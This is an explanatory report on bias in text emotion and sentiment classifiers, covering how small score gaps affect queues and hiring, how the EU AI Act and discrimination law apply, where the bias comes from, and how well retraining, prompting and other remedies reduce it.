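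The company's rule determines which group a biased queue would harm. If the company serves angry customers first, a group whose anger the software mistakes for sadness would wait longer. If it treats angry messages as abusive and sends them to a slower channel, people who write in AAVE would wait longer instead, because classifiers falsely detect anger in their tweets more than twice as often.

Hiring software has a similar gap between what companies sell and what researchers have tested. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) names HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito as companies with products said to reveal employees' emotional or mental states. These products analyse biometric data (bodily or behavioural measurements), whereas nearly all research on affective bias in language concerns text. Hiring software could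 take in text from written answers or interview transcripts. One of the BITS templates, "I am a [group] student", could easily appear in a job application. An employer who ranked applications by TextBlob score would put some deaf or blind applicants lower for mentioning that they are deaf or blind. TextBlob does give these lower scores, but it is conjecture that an employer would use them this way.

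Mohammad lists predicting suicide risk among the research uses of emotion recognition. A platform could go further and use it to flag worrying posts for a moderator or clinician to follow up. If the software missed a post, the writer's distress might go unnoticed. On TalkLife, classifiers confused positive and negative posts more often when men had written them, so men in distress might be easier to miss. But the study also counted positive posts mistaken for negative ones, and it did not follow what happened to the writers, so it doesn't show that any man went without help.

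A word's effect on a sentiment score may distort one task but be useful in another. If VADER lowers a post's score because it contains "depression", the score gives a false impression of attitudes towards people with depression. The same effect could help a program find people who are depressed.

Measuring public opinion differs from the other uses because it requires no decisions about individuals. Governments and health organizations track how people feel about a policy or a public message by averaging thousands of scores. Mohammad recommends working with such aggregates because systems that act on individuals make problems of privacy, manipulation and bias worse. Averaging protects individuals and evens out random errors, but it does not remove a consistent bias. If the software scores every post that mentions disability 0.2 too low, averaging a million of those posts will give a precise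 result that is still 0.2 too low.

Classifiers run on the Los Angeles tweets predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, which shows how this bias could distort a map of emotion. Mohammad also lists policing and intelligence among existing uses of emotion recognition, and calls them controversial. In a hypothetical case, a police force that sent more patrols to neighbourhoods wrongly labelled "angry" would treat their residents unequally.

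Mohammad advises against using emotion recognition for fully automated decisions and suggests treating it as one source of information among many. A person can then read the message and disagree with the label. But he warns that the software may bias the people it is supposed to assist. An employee who sees the label "angry" before opening a complaint doesn't read it with an open mind, so human review offers less protection than an independent opinion would.

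### Are differences of 0.03 too small to matter?

The average gap between groups in the 2018 competition never exceeded 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference no reader would notice in a message. But when a system uses a cut-off, even a tiny difference can change the outcome if the score is close enough to it.

Take a hypothetical company that receives 10,000 messages and gives priority to those with an anger score of at least 0.70. Suppose every message contains a woman's name, and that the software scores each one 0.03 lower than it would with a man's name. Suppose also that without this shift, 2% of the messages would fall in each 0.01 band just above the cut-off. Messages that would have scored from 0.70 up to 0.73 now miss it. That range covers three bands, so the number of messages that lose priority is

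10,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 600

With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, each band would hold 1% of the messages, and 300 would lose priority.

The same shift of 0.03 does more harm when fewer messages get priority. If 3,000 of the messages would have qualified with men's names, 2,400 still qualify with women's, a ratio of 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If only 1,000 would have qualified, 400 still do, and the ratio falls to 0.40.

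The problem remains without a cut-off if the company answers messages in order of score. Suppose half of the 10,000 messages contain men's names and half contain women's, and the scores are as crowded as before. A woman's message whose score drops by 0.03 falls behind about 300 men's messages. If the staff answer 60 messages an hour, she waits about five hours longer.

There is some evidence from real tools that labels can change a great deal when average scores barely move. In *Automated Ableism*, the researchers compared which sentences a tool flagged with and without a disability term. Their measure is

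label distance = 1 − (sentences flagged both times / sentences flagged at least once)

A distance of 0 means the tool flagged the same sentences both times, and 1 means it flagged none of the same ones. For the original Toxic-BERT, the distance was 0.93 for clinical terms, even though these raised its average score by only 0.01. However, the measure excludes sentences the tool never flagged. If the tool flagged very few sentences, a few changes could produce a distance of 0.93, so we can't tell from this figure how many people such a system would affect.

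The objection holds in several situations. If nearly all messages are either calm or furious, few scores lie near the cut-off. With 0.1% of messages in each band instead of 2%, the shift would move only 30 of the 10,000. The number would also be 30 if only 5% of the messages contained a woman's name, since a group term can't affect the score of a message that doesn't contain it. And if the differences go in both directions, the group as a whole loses little, although some individuals still lose priority because of a name.

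The number of organizations that rely on the same software also matters. A prejudiced clerk affects the customers at one desk, but a customer whose name lowers her score will get a lower score from every company that uses the same tool. Mohammad cites this kind of scale as a reason to hold emotion recognition to high standards. The objection applies only to small gaps, not to a drop of 0.4 for "I'm homosexual" or an average drop of 0.25 for clinical terms in VADER.

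### Text and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". This condition appears in Article 3(39) and in the explanatory notes to the law (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*). Biometric data comes from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. The words of an email don't qualify, so a classifier that uses only text is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

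The Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions is less clearly worded, but European Commission guidelines of February 2025 limit it to biometric data and exclude written text. As Future of Privacy Forum points out, the ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and not to emotion recognition systems. That wording alone might seem to prohibit a program that searches employees' emails for anger. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) repeats an example from the Commission's draft guidelines of a system outside the ban, one that analyses the style or tone of an article.

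That example is much more innocent than reading employees' emails. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The law excludes text from the definition, but whether the ban also excludes text depends on the Commission's interpretation.

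Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) explains that typing style counts as biometric data. An employer therefore may not infer anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but on the Commission's reading the ban doesn't stop the employer from inferring it from what she writes. The ban protects employees and job applicants, but not customers. Its exceptions for medical and safety purposes don't cover general wellbeing, so a company can't use webcams to look for burnout in its staff. The ban doesn't prevent the company from searching their messages for signs of burnout.

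This boundary is hard to justify given the Act's reasons for the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these include a weak scientific basis, limited reliability, poor generalizability and the risk of discrimination. Text classifiers have the same kind of problem when they falsely detect anger in AAVE.

A text classifier can still come under the European Commission's *AI Act* because of how an organization uses it. The Act lists several high-risk uses, including software for recruiting and managing workers and some systems that control access to essential services. These categories are separate from emotion recognition and don't depend on biometric data. Software that screens applicants partly by the sentiment of their answers could be high-risk, while a program that sorts complaints for an online shop probably would not be.

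The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which are meant to address bias among other risks, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described above because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement is part of an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a model of hiring software is lawfully on the market before the duties start, its maker can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly.

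### Data protection and discrimination law

Other laws apply whether a system analyses faces, voices or text. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and told the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. The same reasoning could apply to an email from a named customer, which is also personal data.

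Discrimination law applies to how an organization treats people. In the United States, an employer may have to justify a hiring practice that screens out one race or sex disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. This is called disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule is one way to look for evidence of it. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not abolish the law, and individuals can still sue.

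European law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. EU directives prohibit discrimination by race or sex both at work and in the supply of goods and services, but they prohibit discrimination by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only in work and training. A shop whose software kept sending Black customers to the back of the queue could therefore break EU law. Gay customers in the same position would have to rely on national law, which goes further in many countries.

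These laws mostly don't cover harm by representation, since a false report about disabled customers doesn't by itself treat any of them worse. Even people who have lost a job or waited longer must first find out that a score was responsible. Mohammad recommends telling people when software has contributed to a decision and giving them a way to contest it. He also recommends publishing accuracy separately for each group, which would give claimants some of the evidence they need. To measure accuracy by group, a company has to know which group its customers or applicants belong to, and asking them raises privacy problems.

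## Where does affective bias come from, and what reduces it?

An emotion classifier can learn to associate a group with a feeling from the text its language model was trained on, or from the labels people gave to the classifier's training examples. The learning method can then strengthen, weaken or reverse that association. Researchers have seldom changed one of these three factors while holding the others fixed, which they would need to do to measure how much each contributes.

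### Emotion words near group terms

Kadan and colleagues searched the training text itself. They drew up lists of 735 emotion words ("happy" and "bliss" count towards joy) and about 1,000 group terms ("Islam" and "Quran" count towards Muslims). A program then went through the text and counted the sentences that contained both, say, a fear word and a Muslim term. The published percentages add up to about 100 for each group, so they are shares of this kind:

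fear share for Muslims = sentences with a fear word and a Muslim term / the same count added up over all four emotions

The text included Wikipedia, a collection of books, and samples of WebText and C4, the web pages that GPT-2 and T5 were trained on. It also included the labelled tweets the researchers used to fine-tune all four classifiers.

| Text | Fear: Christian | Fear: Muslim | Anger: European American | Anger: African American |
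|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.81% | 17.03% | 10.44% | 10.68% |
| Books | 14.65% | 21.42% | 15.09% | 17.06% |
| WebText sample | 16.66% | 36.00% | 15.05% | 16.53% |
| C4 sample | 9.33% | 23.09% | 7.06% | 7.71% |
| Labelled tweets | 36.84% | 62.16% | 22.55% | 52.17% |

Fear had a larger share for Muslim terms than for Christian terms in every collection, but the link between Black people and anger hardly appears in the pre-training text, where the two racial groups' shares of anger differ by less than two percentage points. That link is strong only in the labelled tweets. The African American percentages there are consistent with only 46 sentences: 24 for anger, 5 for fear, 6 for joy and 11 for sadness. A single widely tweeted news story could account for much of the difference.

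The count does not distinguish between people who feel an emotion and people who are its target. "Muslims feared another attack on the mosque" and "The neighbours feared the Muslim family" would each add one to the same total, although only the second expresses fear of Muslims.

Kadan and colleagues list several cases in which the text and the predictions are skewed in the same direction, but not the cases in which they differ. They say only that the listed cases hint at a causal link. In the WebText sample, joy made up 48% of the total for Christian terms and 25% for Muslim terms, yet the GPT-2 classifier gave the joy label to more Muslim sentences than Christian ones. The sample and the labels also differed in direction for anger and sadness, and agreed on only one of the four emotions, fear.

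The labelled tweets fit the predictions better. They match GPT-2's labels for Christians and Muslims on every emotion except joy. Fear also has a much larger share for European American terms than for African American ones in the tweets (31% against 11%), and BERT and T5 gave white people the higher fear scores. In the pre-training text, the two shares are almost equal. The fine-tuning data may therefore matter more than the far larger pre-training text. This is a conjecture based on very few sentences, but a researcher could easily test it by deleting those sentences, fine-tuning the model again and checking whether the bias goes away.

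### Bias in the labels

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) tested a Polish model that their own laboratory had built to score the valence of a text from 0 to 100. They gave it the names of well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. A name alone expresses no feeling, but the politicians' party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variance in the scores for names alone, 52% for neutral sentences and 66.2% for political ones.

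These percentages are inflated because the analysis fitted five variables (four for party and one for gender) to only 22 politicians. Five variables with no connection to the scores would explain about 5/21 of the variance, or 24%, by chance. Corrected for this, the percentages are 55%, 37% and 56%, which is still a lot. Gender's contribution means little because only two of the politicians were women.

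The researchers then deleted the 459 labelled training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The explained variance fell to 42%, 22% and 10%, and the last two figures are no higher than expected by chance. For bare names, the gap between the governing coalition and the centrist Koalicja Obywatelska shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. The deleted texts had evidently caused much of the bias.

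Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the bias to the 20 annotators, all psychology students. They think the annotators unwittingly marked down texts about the governing coalition, despite instructions to rate the emotion in the text. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because deleting a text removes both its wording and its label. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the bias came from hostile annotators or hostile tweets. The researchers reply that the average valence of the texts about a politician did not explain the model's score for the name. But those averages came from the same annotators, so unfair labels would have lowered them too.

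Fifteen of the annotators also answered two political questions, and all fifteen supported gay people's freedom to live as they choose. Yet the model scored politicians from Konfederacja, the most conservative party, about as high as the centrists. Dislike of the government fits this pattern better than progressive opinions do.

Psychologists have more direct evidence that stereotypes affect how people read emotions. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which observers watched identical reactions from an infant. The observers tended to see anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

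Human ratings are an uncertain standard for measuring affective bias. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), a study of models that take in more than text, reports that raters gave female actors higher intensity ratings than male actors. A model that overrates women introduces a bias if the women really displayed more emotion, but adds to an existing bias if the raters were biased. The ratings alone do not show which is the case.

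### What the learning method adds

Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a simple baseline in their 2018 test. It represented each tweet only by its words and used no language resource besides the training tweets, so any bias must have come from those tweets. The gap between its scores for sentences with African American and European American names was small and varied by less than 0.002 from one sentence to another.

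The baseline's gap also mostly ran the opposite way from that of most submissions. It gave European American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for valence, and matched the majority only on joy. (On fear, it also matched the BERT and T5 classifiers of 2023, which were trained on the same tweets.) The other systems' tendency to link African American names with negative emotions therefore probably came from something their developers had added, such as word embeddings or lists of emotion words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not draw this inference, because they lacked details of what each team had used. They conclude that learning methods combined with language resources can accentuate, reverse or mask a bias in the training data.

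Developers further train large language models with reinforcement learning, in which a second model rewards the kind of answers people prefer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard version of this training improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. One reason is that the second model gave the same answer a higher reward if the prompt described a white person or a man. The study measured the quality of answers, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning also widens differences in the emotions that models attribute to people.

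### Instructions against retraining

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt rather than the model. Herbert and colleagues tested three prompt changes against retraining, using Mistral 7B and the 1,000 gender-swapped captions. The first added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have." The second added two example captions, one about a woman and one about a man wiping their eyes over a photograph, with the same emotions for both. The third asked the model to explain its reasoning before it answered.

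For the retraining, they took 100 other captions and made a copy of each with the gender swapped and the emotion labels unchanged. They repeated every caption ten times with its labels in a different order, so the model would not learn the order, then fine-tuned the model on all of these captions. The table compares the methods. Its last column, calculated from the published totals, shows how many more emotion labels the model gave to the women's captions than to the men's.

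| Method | Emotions with a significant gender difference (of 26) | Extra labels for women |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3.0% |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 1 | 2.3% |
| Two examples | 5 | 1.9% |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning on swapped captions | 0 | 0.5% |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that only training removed the bias. The middle column only weakly supports this, because about one of 26 tests would be significant by chance, so the unchanged model had no clear bias to remove. Better evidence comes from the last column and from the test statistics behind the middle column, which averaged about 0.9 for the unchanged model and 0.3 after fine-tuning. Both show that the fine-tuned model treated the two versions of a caption more alike.

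The effect of the worked examples is harder to judge. They produced five significant differences, which would happen by chance only about once in a hundred tries if the tests were independent. But the gap in total labels narrowed slightly. Prompts of this kind can evidently shift a model's bias from one emotion to another.

The researchers did not compare the answers with the annotators' labels, so these results don't show whether the answers were right. The fine-tuned model gave nearly twice as many labels as the original, 5,739 against 3,008 for the women's captions. If many of the extra labels were wrong, the model would have become fairer only by making the same mistakes about everyone.

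A second experiment in the study shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's emotion predictions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with the gender removed. Their predictions differed significantly for 14 of the 26 emotions. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times and fear 23 times, while the copy trained on captions about men predicted suffering 20 times and fear 59 times. However, the two training sets also described different scenes, and the researchers did not compare copies trained on different sets of captions about the same gender. The differences may therefore be due as much to the scenes as to the gender of the people in them.

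Prompting also achieved little in other studies. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompt-based remedies in simulated hiring decisions, and neither worked. In the Los Angeles study, Dorn and colleagues added labelled examples and explanations, some written by AAVE speakers, to their prompts, but the models' accuracy barely changed.

Swapping group terms is simple for "he" and "she" but soon produces nonsense with other terms, such as a rabbi who leads prayers in a mosque. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to choose replacement words and check each new sentence for grammar, factual accuracy and fit with its context. The paper measured how evenly the resulting text represented different groups, but it only hypothesizes that a model trained on this text would have weaker stereotypes.

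### Penalising differences between pairs

A developer can also build the comparison into training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, did this for text that a language model writes. When GPT-2 continued a sentence that began "My friend is a baker, and we", the results were more positive than when the friend was an accountant. To measure this gap, they generated many continuations of each sentence and scored their sentiment from 0 to 1. When both sets have the same number of scores, the distance they used amounts to sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the scores in order and averaging the differences between them.

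Generating thousands of sentences at every step of training would cost too much, so they compared the model's internal representations of the two openings instead. Training then minimised

total loss = error in predicting the next word + λ × difference between the two representations

where λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. One version compared the whole representation. The other first passed it through a small classifier that kept mainly the information about sentiment, so that the model could still treat bakers and accountants differently in other ways.

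The second version reduced bias as measured by human ratings as well as by software. When people rated 50 continuations for a designer and 50 for an accountant, the distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056. For sentences about Libya and Iceland, it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These are small samples from two comparisons, but the drops are large.

The price was relevance. The next table gives results for the model trained on news, with the penalty on sentiment.

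| Penalty (λ) | Continuations related to the opening | Continuations that mention the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

With the strongest penalty, the model mentioned the friend's occupation only about a quarter as often as it did without the penalty. The version that compared whole representations mentioned it even less. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts real text, was 17.9 both without the penalty and with the strongest one, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the drop. Huang and colleagues point out that a model could fully satisfy the penalty by ignoring the group term and writing the same continuation for everyone.

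An emotion classifier of that kind would treat the Muslim and the Christian teacher at the school gate alike. To try to prevent this, Demir and colleagues collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They apply the penalty only to pairs where it should not.

Their most refined penalty also allows for a biased rewarding model. Suppose one prompt concerns a woman and the other a man. Software rewrites the man's answers so that they refer to a woman, and the rewarding model scores both sets as replies to the woman's prompt. The training then reduces

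(average reward of her answers − average reward of his answers, reworded for her)²

together with the same quantity for the man's prompt. Any general preference for men's prompts drops out, because each comparison uses a single prompt. Different wording costs nothing as long as the answers are equally good. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups while overall quality held up, and that the models still adapted when race or gender was relevant. Nobody has yet applied this to emotion labels, and the hardest part, deciding which differences matter, would remain a human judgment.

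For emotion recognition from speech, *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) penalizes the gender gap in whichever language has the largest one. In tests on English, Japanese and German, this narrowed the gaps more consistently than the methods it was compared with and gave the best overall performance. Reducing bias therefore does not always reduce accuracy, although a method that works on voices may not work on text. Kadan and colleagues left reducing bias to future work, but they expect constraints during fine-tuning to be more practical than retraining on cleaner text, because retraining is expensive.

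### Altering word representations

Another approach is to change a model's word representations directly. In older word embeddings, a developer can estimate a direction that separates "he" from "she" and remove it from words such as "nurse" that should have no gender. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which swapping group terms in the training data preserved a model's performance much better than removing the direction did. The method also rests on the assumption that less bias in the embeddings means less bias in the finished system, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two in their trials.

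A newer variant, activation steering, alters a large language model's internal state while it is running, so it requires no retraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests it on six models that tend to move away from the dialect when continuing text written in it. Setting the steering too strong might produce a caricature of the dialect. In the study's check, 5.1% of the steered continuations counted as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the ordinary ones. The study concerns how models write the dialect, and nobody has established whether steering would also stop a classifier from labeling harmless AAVE tweets as angry.

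### Labels and texts from the community

Dorn and colleagues recommend that developers collect labels from the community that wrote the texts. Their study supports this only indirectly, because they used ingroup labels to judge existing systems and did not train a system on them to see how much its predictions would improve. The approach is still worth trying, since a classifier cannot learn that an insult is banter if every annotator marked it as anger.

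Ingroup labels suit a case like AAVE, where it is clear which knowledge the annotators need. Plisiecki and colleagues are doubtful about balancing teams of annotators in general, because researchers do not know which annotator traits affect the labels, and balancing many traits would take a very large team.

Training on texts from the affected communities has been tested directly as a way to reduce bias. Latimer's developers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. For each model, the table shows the error rate on AAVE tweets divided by the error rate on General American English tweets.

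| Error | GPT-4o mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
| False anger | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False disgust | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missed joy | 4.0 | 3.5 |

All three ratios fell, but Latimer still falsely predicted anger more than twice as often in AAVE. Its average F1 was also slightly lower, at 0.56 against 0.59. With 875 tweets and no margins of error for the ratios, the drop from 2.8 to 2.6 could be due to chance. A small effect on tweets is not surprising, because folk tales and oral histories are very different from tweets and have no emotion labels.

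The prompt can undo part of the effect of fine-tuning. With a plain instruction, the two models' labels were fairly far apart, at a distance of 0.33. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, the distance fell to 0.14. A developer who uses a more inclusive model may therefore lose some of the difference by adding examples to the prompt.

### Going back to word lists

For research, Plisiecki and colleagues suggest the more drastic remedy of replacing trained models with word lists, or at least checking one against the other. People rate the words in these lists one at a time and out of context, so their opinion of a politician is unlikely to affect the ratings.

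Word lists are much less accurate than trained classifiers. Huang and colleagues used both kinds of tool to score their generated sentences. On a standard sentiment test, a BERT-based classifier was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a count of positive and negative words. Word lists can also be biased, as VADER's low scores for clinical disability terms show.

One advantage of a word list is that anyone can read it. A developer who finds that "disorder" lowers the score of every post about a disability can delete that entry, which isn't possible in a pre-trained model. But deleting it also means missing the word in posts where it really is negative.
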